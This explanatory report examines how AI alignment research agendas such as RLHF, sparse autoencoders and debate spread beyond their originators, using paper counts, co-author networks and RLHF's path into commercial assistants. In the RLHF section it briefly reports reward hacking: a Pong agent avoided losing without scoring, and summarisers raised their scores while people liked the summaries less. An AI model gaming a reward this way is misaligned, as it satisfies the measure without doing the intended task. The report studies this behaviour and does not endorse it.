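# How AI alignment research agendas spread beyond their originators

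## What it means for an alignment agenda to spread

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The field is young and has grown quickly. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) counted fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022. Much of this work falls into agendas, which are named programmes of research, each with its own problem, method and reason for expecting the method to succeed. Some agendas now occupy many people who never worked with the founders, while others have stayed for years with the one or two people who began them.

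Learning from human feedback illustrates the definition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues started from the problem that people often recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it. In their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compared pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The researchers then fitted a reward function (a numerical score for behaviour) to those choices and trained the system to raise its score. The method looked promising because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip.

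Few agendas have clear boundaries. Kirchner and colleagues noted that the field has no universally accepted division into subfields. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, listed about 70 agendas for the twelve months to November 2025, grouping work by similar methods, similar aims, or shared leaders and collaborators. Its list runs from Anthropic's tightly organised study of the circuits inside neural networks to "iterative alignment", a category with no leader that covers most of the training that companies use to improve a model's behaviour. An agenda will seem to have spread further if it is defined more broadly, so any comparison has to start by defining the agendas.

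### Originators and independent groups

An agenda's originators are the people who first set it out and their immediate team. An agenda spreads when people outside that team work on it or use its method. An outside group is independent if no originator is an author of its work, employs its members or supervises them.

The stricter test is needed because alignment researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant by building on RLHF and replacing part of the human feedback with an AI model's judgements. Dario Amodei co-wrote that paper, and he had also co-written the 2017 human-feedback paper while at OpenAI. Anthropic was a new company using the method, but one of the method's originators worked there, so counting it as independent evidence for the appeal of RLHF would overstate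 how far the idea had spread without its originators.

### Four things called spread

Other groups may continue the research. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described a simple technique for separating the features that a neural network mixes together in its internal activity. The technique uses a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. Conjecture, a start-up, kept its code proprietary, so outsiders repeated the simulated experiment and published their own code in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the researcher Adam Shai also replicated the result. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) followed with a larger study on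 language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The team came from four other organisations but included Lee Sharkey, who had co-written the Conjecture report. The study therefore counts as spread but, unlike Bricken's replication, fails the test of independence.

Companies may also use a method in their products. By the end of 2022, Bai and colleagues had described RLHF as widely used, citing systems from several developers. Arb Research loosely estimates that iterative alignment accounts for more than 500 full-time posts, though this covers much besides RLHF. A company can train its assistant on human comparisons because customers like the result, without any interest in the agenda's original question.

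Sometimes only an agenda's name spreads. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for the attempt to work out the computations inside a network from its parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this approach for image classifiers in *Zoom In*. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that many of them later adopted Olah's label, and cite the newer community's students, grants and energy as attractions. The two authors distinguish four current meanings of the term. The narrowest requires a causal account of how a network's internal parts produce its output, and the broadest covers all interpretability research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead reports little broad adoption of the label in academia. On either account, some of the papers that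 use the label continue work that began before it was coined.

Conversely, an idea can survive under another name. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) wanted to stop a system with a faulty goal from doing irreversible damage. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Even randomly generated goals made the system more careful in small simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the penalty but allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the other goals, and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Its title places the idea within scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable system.

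These differences make spread hard to measure by searching for papers. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" will include relabelled work and so overstate the growth of Olah's programme. A search of titles for "attainable utility" will miss the 2026 paper. Neither search would find a company that uses a method but publishes nothing about it.

### The agendas compared

Ten agendas give a reasonable range of outcomes. Human feedback, constitutional AI, mechanistic interpretability and sparse autoencoders have all found users or researchers elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders are a method within mechanistic interpretability, but they have their own origin and history of adoption. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, which outsiders have also continued. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced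 what are now called assistance games, which model a human and a robot with a common goal. Arb Research still lists them as a current agenda under the newer name.

Iterated amplification is harder to classify. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei presented it as a standalone training strategy in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) used its basic framework, so it influenced other plans as a component, whether or not it lasted as a separate programme.

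Infra-Bayesianism and shard theory spread less far beyond their originators. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning that Diffractor and Vanessa presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a set of forum posts that began in August 2020. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, named the pair as Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arb Research's 2025 entry for Kosoy's wider programme lists three people, two of whom are the founders. Shard theory is an account of how values form, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) is a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoc.

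| Agenda | Founding paper or post | Employer or university | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | UC Berkeley | A human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows at first, so the human has reason to teach and the robot to learn. |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017, Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI and DeepMind | A system learns a reward from people's comparisons of its behaviour and trains against it. |
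| Debate | 2018, Irving and colleagues | OpenAI | Two AI systems argue before a human judge, on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. |
| Iterated amplification | 2018, Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI | Solutions to easier subproblems combine into a training signal for a problem too hard to judge directly. |
| Attainable utility preservation | 2019, Turner and colleagues | Oregon State University and UC Berkeley | A penalty discourages actions that change what else the system could achieve. |
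| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020, Olah and colleagues | OpenAI | Researchers can read meaningful algorithms from the features in a network and the connections between them. |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Kosoy) | An agent whose hypotheses are all too simple for the real world plans for the worst case across sets of possibilities. |
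| Sparse autoencoders | 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Conjecture | A small network separates mixed internal activity into features that people can interpret. |
| Shard theory | 2022, Pope and Turner | Oregon State University and UC Berkeley | Rewards form "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. |
| Constitutional AI | 2022, Bai and colleagues | Anthropic | A model criticises, revises and ranks outputs by a short list of written principles. |

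The dates mark when each agenda began as a programme, but several of the ideas are older. Christiano and colleagues credited a long line of earlier research on learning from ratings and rankings, and said their own contribution was scaling it up. Cunningham and colleagues traced the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders to work from 1997.

### Enablers and rival explanations

An enabler is a factor that might cause an agenda to spread and that somebody could supply on purpose. One of five plausible enablers is institutional adoption, in which a company or large laboratory takes up a method and pays people to work on it. Another is benchmarks, which are shared tests with a score. They let newcomers demonstrate progress without a founder vouching for them. For example, Christiano and colleagues could use Atari games and simulated robots that other researchers already knew. Open tools, such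 as released code and trained models, make a first experiment easier.

Trained students carry an agenda to new places. Saphra and Wiegreffe single out MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors, as a key route into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. The last thing that helps an agenda spread is a paper that states its problem, method and result clearly enough for a stranger to take the next step. Infra-Bayesianism is an example of an agenda without one. Its founders no longer recommend their original sequence as an introduction, because the notation is obsolete and they did not write it with teaching in mind.

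The enablers would matter little under either of two rival explanations: that a method spreads because it is commercially useful, or because it works better than the alternatives. Bai and colleagues wanted, among other things, to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels, a saving any developer would value whatever it thought about alignment. In the same study, crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained with AI feedback on harm to earlier ones trained with human feedback on harm. A single result can thus support both explanations, and this one came from a company that was adopting the method at the same time.

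The explanations make different predictions. If commercial usefulness drives spread, tools and benchmarks should follow corporate demand, and an agenda with excellent tools but no product should remain small. If merit drives it, a method should have beaten its competitors before most adopters took it up. If enablers such as tools and fellowships have an effect of their own, new outside work should appear after a tool is released or a fellowship starts, even though the method's results and market have not changed.

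### The problem of selecting on success

A handful of cases cannot show which of these seven factors helped agendas spread, especially when some cases were chosen because they succeeded. A feature shared by every successful agenda may not explain their success, since unsuccessful agendas may have had it just as often. Olah and colleagues invited readers to join an open collaboration on Slack. Diffractor and Vanessa also invited readers to a group reading on Discord, hoping to find collaborators, but infra-Bayesianism stayed small. Someone who studied only mechanistic interpretability might therefore overestimate the effect of open invitations. The effect of training programmes is hard to judge for the same reason, because shard theory trained newcomers too. The overview *Shard Theory* came out of a "Team Shard" within MATS.

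The written record is also selective. Arb Research acknowledges that its list mostly captures legible work on problems that already lend themselves to papers. An agenda that spread through conversation or private documents may never reach the list. If such agendas are missing, every success on the list will have legible papers, even if those papers contributed little to the success.

An apparent cause of an agenda's spread can also be a result of it. Outsiders wrote open code for sparse autoencoders because Conjecture's result had already interested them and Conjecture's code was closed. A later observer could easily mistake the public code for the original cause of the method's popularity.

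Seven factors, each present or absent, allow 128 combinations, but the table has only ten rows. The rows are also not independent, because some of the founding papers share authors or an employer. Amodei co-wrote four of them and Paul Christiano three, while Turner and Dylan Hadfield-Menell each contributed to two. Four of the papers had authors who worked at OpenAI.

That overlap makes statistical analysis harder but helps with comparison. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the papers on human feedback, debate and iterated amplification, which all appeared in 2017 and 2018, and each paper had authors employed by OpenAI. The standing of Christiano, Amodei or OpenAI can hardly explain why the three agendas then spread quite differently. Close comparisons like this, along with cases where an agenda had an enabler and still failed to spread, can rule out an explanation or show that it is insufficient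 alone. They are much less useful for judging how much weight each remaining explanation deserves.

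## Counting papers and mapping co-authors

Published papers are the easiest record of spread to count, and several teams have used them to measure AI safety research, the wider field that includes alignment. Some counted papers by topic or grouped them by citation, and others mapped who wrote with whom. Their results are more informative about the conditions in which agendas spread than about any one agenda, because they studied the field as a whole.

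### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026 researchers classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

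Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The total number of accepted papers grew more than fourfold over the same period. At its 2019 share, safety would have had about 40 papers in 2026. The largest proportional increase since 2020 was from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities, found similar percentages. It covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Safety papers made up 0.5% of papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the three-conference count.

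| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of ideal agents) | 27 | 37 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 9 | 2 |
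| All safety papers, including other subfields | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated methods, because both teams used models from the DeepSeek family and very similar lists of subfields. Silva did check the labels against a model from another developer. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but for only 85% on whether that concern was a main aim or a side remark. The second judgement matters because it removed almost a third of the candidate safety papers.

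Interpretability and alignment training together make up nearly half of the safety papers in the three-conference count. These subfields are much broader than the agendas within them. "Interpretability" covers Chris Olah's programme and work independent of it, and "alignment training" covers human feedback, AI feedback and much else. Debate would fall under scalable oversight, and infra-Bayesianism most naturally under agent foundations. The table therefore shows which areas grew large enough for an agenda to reach many new researchers, but not whether those researchers adopted it.

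### Papers with ties to safety organisations

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a tie to at least one of them, through an author's affiliation or an acknowledgement. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The researchers estimate that the search missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this would add only a percentage point or two.

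Papers with a tie grew thirtyfold, while papers without one rose from 4 to 804. The 2019 share is based on nine papers and could easily have been quite different, but no plausible error there would change the finding that most recent safety papers come from outside the field's established organisations. These counts don't show whether the newcomers share those organisations' reasons for doing the work.

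The 804 papers can't be treated as independent in the sense needed here, because the list covers employers and funders, and an agenda's originators may be neither. An originator's former student at an unlisted university counts as untied. A professor with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder credited in 120 of the safety papers, counts as tied even if she has never met an originator.

The lead institution alone is a poor guide to who was involved in a paper, because company researchers often co-author or mentor work that somebody else leads. Google DeepMind, for example, led 42 of the safety papers but had an affiliated author on 107.

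### Grouping papers by citation

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains a Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people.

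They took keywords from overviews of the field and found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers used at least one of them. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers per cluster, they kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers. All AI clusters together held more than 1.9 million, so safety made up less than 1% of AI research.

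This method can find relevant papers that use none of the keywords, provided they cite the same literature. It works less well for isolating an agenda. Papers on human feedback were in a cluster with papers on robots that learn from demonstrations and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. The most-cited works in the three reward-learning clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, before Christiano and colleagues published their human-feedback method in 2017. Toner and Acharya also thought that much of this research was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

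The sorting took a lot of judgement. For the cluster that contains human feedback, the brief gives the relevant share as 81% in one table and 56% in another. The clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. A major update to the map in August 2021, before the brief came out, replaced all eight clusters, and Toner and Acharya had to list the nearest equivalents. Anyone tracking an agenda this way over several years would have to separate real growth from changes in the map.

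### A co-author map of 200 papers

Co-authorship is more useful than citations for testing independence, because it shows whom researchers worked with rather than whose work they read. A group of doctoral students in social science mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, starting from landmark papers and checking the selection against four expert reading lists.

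They used betweenness centrality to find the authors who connect otherwise separate parts of the network. The method links any two people who have written a paper together, then finds the shortest chain of links between each pair of people. An author's betweenness is the number of those chains that pass through them. Suppose five company researchers wrote a paper with Ana, and five university researchers wrote another with her. Each of the 25 company–university pairs is connected only through Ana, so she scores 25 and everyone else scores 0.

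The students also weighted each link, reasoning that people on a long author list know one another less well. For a paper with n authors, each pair received 1/√(n − 1). They attributed this formula to the physicist M. E. J. Newman, but his published version has no square root. Newman (2001), in *Scientific collaboration networks. II. Shortest paths, weighted networks, and centrality*, used 1/(n − 1), as if a scientist divided their time equally among their co-authors. He then added up the weights from all the papers two people shared. In his example, two people share three papers with four, two and three authors, so their link has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6.

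| Authors on the paper | Link per pair, students' formula | Link per pair, Newman's formula | Sum of one author's links, students' formula | Sum of one author's links, Newman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/√1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/√4 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 17 | 1/√16 = 0.25 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 4 | 1 |

As the last two columns show, every paper adds 1 to an author's total under Newman's formula, however many people wrote it. With the square root, a 17-author paper adds four times as much as a two-author paper, so papers by large teams count for more. This would affect much of the map, because the 200 papers average at least nine authors each. It would not affect betweenness scores that count only the steps in a chain.

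The students used another formula for institutions, ln(1 + ab), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A ten-author paper with five from each gives ln(26), or about 3.26, while a nine-to-one split gives ln(10), or about 2.30. The formula scores an even split as a stronger collaboration, but the logarithm makes the gap much smaller than it is between the raw products, 25 and 9.

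The most relevant finding is that people who had different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most had moved between institutions in mid-career, often between universities and industry. Dario Amodei's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits this pattern. The finding does not establish that ideas spread through these people, because anyone who publishes with two otherwise separate groups will score highly, as Ana did, whether or not either group learned from the other.

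More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network, but this doesn't necessarily mean the community was unusually close. *Who is the best connected scientist?*, a longer account of Newman's research, found that the largest connected group held around 80% or 90% of authors in most of the scientific databases it covered. It also cast doubt on what co-authorship links mean where teams are large. High-energy physics papers had about nine authors on average, and researchers in that field averaged 173 collaborators over five years, more than anyone was likely to know well.

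Critics of the 200-paper map objected mainly to the choice of papers. One suggested that adding the publication lists of training programmes and non-profits would bring the total to 400 or 500, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Another pointed out that the selection reflected what a few communities treat as canon, and that about 5,000 papers had cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200.

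Critics also questioned the finding that universities were more central than AI companies. Fellowships use mentors from other organizations, and fellows may list their home university as their affiliation, so some work credited to universities may have been done through a fellowship. The students agreed that this could distort the results and that a larger, less selective set of papers would be an important check.

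Selecting landmark papers is a serious problem for studying spread, because a founding paper is much more likely to become a landmark than a later extension by outside researchers. A map of the canon will therefore tend to make originators look central and leave out many of the people who took up their work.

### The divide between safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a much larger co-author study, examined how far safety researchers collaborate with those who study the ethics of AI, including bias and fairness. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

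The second filter was necessary because the keywords alone let in too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers, but the false-positive rate (the share of irrelevant papers wrongly accepted) was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The safety list included general words such as "testing" and "validation".

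Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by its mix of safety and ethics keywords, and each author by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. Both results were statistically significant when compared with randomised versions of the network.

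The separation is probably real but smaller than 83.1% suggests. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to share a label. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. The 58.0% figure is also less striking given that the same share was 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network and would exist whatever the authors worked on.

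Other results in the study suggest the same. About half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field and same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

### Measuring the spread of one agenda

None of these teams measured whether a single agenda had spread beyond its originators, but the same kind of data would let them. The natural measure is the share of an agenda's papers in which no author is an originator or has previously co-authored a paper with one.

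A researcher would first settle on a list of originators, then read papers to decide which belong to the agenda, since a keyword search would include too many that don't. The researcher would then check each paper's author list for an originator and, if there is none, look for any author who had written a paper with an originator before this one appeared.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an agenda has 40 papers:

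| Authors | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one originator | 10 | 25% |
| No originator, but at least one earlier co-author of an originator | 12 | 30% |
| Neither | 18 | 45% |

The independent share is 18/40, or 45%. Excluding only the originators' own papers would have given 30/40, or 75%. Among real papers, the sparse autoencoder study by Cunningham and colleagues would go in the top row because Lee Sharkey co-wrote it.

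Checking for earlier co-authorship only approximates the test of independence, which also covers employers and supervisors. The check identifies many former students, who often publish with their supervisors, but misses colleagues at the same company who have never published together. If 3 of the 18 papers counted as independent came from a company that employed an originator, the independent share would fall to 15/40, or 37.5%.

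Long author lists cause the opposite error. Someone who once co-wrote an unrelated 17-author paper with an originator would count as part of the founders' circle. Newman's formula gives that link a weight of only 1/16, so a minimum weight of, say, 1/4 would exclude it. If this moved 4 of the 12 papers into the independent group, and no other correction applied, the independent share would rise to 22/40, or 55%. A careful study would report the whole range of shares.

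The result also needs a baseline, as in Roytburg and Miller's study, because some originators have hundreds of co-authors and others only a few, which makes the same test harder for some agendas to pass. In the example, 12 of the 30 papers not written by an originator (40%) have at least one author who had previously written with one. If the same were true of 35% of safety papers in general, the originators' collaborators would be only slightly over-represented, whereas a baseline of 5% would mean that the agenda still depended heavily on them.

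The share should appear beside the number of papers per year, because it also rises when founders stop publishing. Counting separate groups would also help. Eighteen papers from one laboratory show that one outside team took an interest, while eighteen from ten laboratories would be much better evidence of spread.

Even a high independent share would not mean that anyone had checked the founders' results, because outsiders can extend a method for years without repeating the experiment that made it look promising. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it coded.

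### What papers, citations and keywords miss

All these measures depend on finding an agenda's papers, and much alignment research never appears at a conference. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly from two large databases of peer-reviewed work. They acknowledged leaving out most preprints and the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish and argue. Infra-Bayesianism began as a series of forum posts, and Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders also appeared online rather than at a conference. The count of 27 conference papers on agent foundations is therefore a minimum for that subfield, perhaps well below the true total.

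A method can also become so common that people stop classifying it as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a rough count of preprints on RLHF, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became standard practice in machine learning. The three-conference count includes 457 papers on all kinds of alignment training over eight years. The two counts cover different kinds of publication, but the gap between them suggests that counting only safety papers gives the largest underestimates for the agendas that have spread furthest.

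ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, therefore had to write its own definition, which it refined by having staff at the Georgetown centre label articles. Keywords are no substitute for a definition, partly because their meanings vary. Silva points out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to matching up two images.

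Keyword searches also miss renamed ideas, such as the later version of the attainable-utility penalty. A citation search would find such a paper if it cited the original, but would also return many papers that mention the original only in passing. Toner and Acharya suspected that many papers cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, only for a well-known paradox about which tasks are hard for computers.

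A paper may also cite work to criticise it. The doctoral students chose co-authorship over citations partly because it is hard to tell whether a citation is favourable. But a measure of spread should depend on how much work the critic did. It should count a researcher who runs a new debate experiment and finds that debate fails, but not one who dismisses debate in a sentence. A citation index records both papers in the same way.

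## Learning from human feedback in deployed systems

Counting papers misses companies that use a method without publishing research on it, but many developers describe how they trained the models they release. Their reports make it possible to trace RLHF from simulated robots in 2017 to commercial assistants, and to check which of its originators worked at each company that adopted it.

### How the method works

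RLHF begins with people choosing between two outputs, such as two answers to the same question. Researchers ask people to choose because they are less consistent when they score outputs. Christiano and colleagues noticed this with video clips, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues noticed it with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

The researchers then train a reward model, a network that gives each output a score, to predict those choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, to turn scores into probabilities. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is:

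P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, so if most people chose B, its score would rise relative to A's. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts the winner in a similar way.

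In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs score more highly. This can go wrong, because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, an idea they took from earlier research by Jaques and others:

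R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the output. The model in training produces y with probability π(y|x), the starting model produces it with probability ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an output has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its score by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3.

### From simulated robots to text

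One forerunner of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method was TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. TAMER learned a reward function from a human trainer, but only for tasks it could master quickly. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, while Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of short segments but simulated the human answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed Akrour's basic approach and that they chose their questions much as Wilson's group had.

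Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but the clips were short, so this took less than ten times as much human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons trained the system almost as well as the true reward did. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system still failed to beat the first level of Qbert.

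Almost any university could afford these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They didn't penalise systems for drifting from their starting behaviour, because that behaviour was random and not worth preserving. Instead, they kept the reward model accurate by collecting new comparisons throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

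Other reinforcement learning researchers noticed the 2017 method well before it was used in a product. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) described the method as an extension of earlier preference learning, and *B-Pref* (2021) built a benchmark on its framework.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Training on 5,000 human choices was enough for the model to continue stories in a positive or descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. When trained to summarise with 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results no better than the source's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers had checked for copying as a quick test of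 accuracy, and so had taught the models to copy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much more effort into the labelling. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labellers agreed with them. Agreement reached 77%. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. For a tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the lead over imitation.

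The study also gave a clear example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the drift penalty on an early version, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the summaries with higher scores were the ones people liked less. The method had also come to require a lot of computing and human labour. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons.

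### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) applied the method to the general requests that OpenAI's customers typed into its models. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which saved time because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to guide reinforcement learning, as in the summarisation study.

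OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it.

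Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Tuning initially lowered performance on several standard language tests, a drop the researchers called an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, and warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, but on conversations, and released it on 30 November 2022. OpenAI published no experiment comparing ChatGPT with a version trained without human comparisons, so ChatGPT's popularity is good evidence that people wanted an assistant like it, but much weaker evidence of how much RLHF contributed.

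### The founders' departures and the method's adoption

By the time InstructGPT appeared, all three OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper had left the company. Dario Amodei resigned in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, where Tom Brown joined him. Paul Christiano left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper at DeepMind, had moved to OpenAI, where he was one of InstructGPT's two team leaders. He left for Anthropic in May 2024.

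| Date | Developer | Model trained with RLHF | Authors of the 2017 paper at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT | Leike |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | A research assistant that preceded Claude | Amodei and Brown |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a research prototype | Shane Legg, among others |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Leike |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download | None |
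| September 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen | None |

The early adopters all employed one of the agenda's founders, so they fail the test of independence. Christiano also co-authored the InstructGPT paper, for work he had done before leaving OpenAI. Meta and Alibaba pass the test, but they adopted the method only after its use in ChatGPT had shown what it could do in a product.

Anthropic adopted learning from human feedback too early to be reacting to InstructGPT, whose paper came out only a month before its own. Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), reported that this tuning made small models do worse on standard language tests, while large ones did as well or better. It concluded that there was "little reason" to deploy a model without such tuning. Developers with no interest in alignment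 could accept this argument.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning remained a barrier for smaller groups because it required training several networks and repeatedly generating text during training, and it was often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a public model that others had trained with RLHF on Anthropic's data. They could not find a setting at which it did better than their untuned baseline model.

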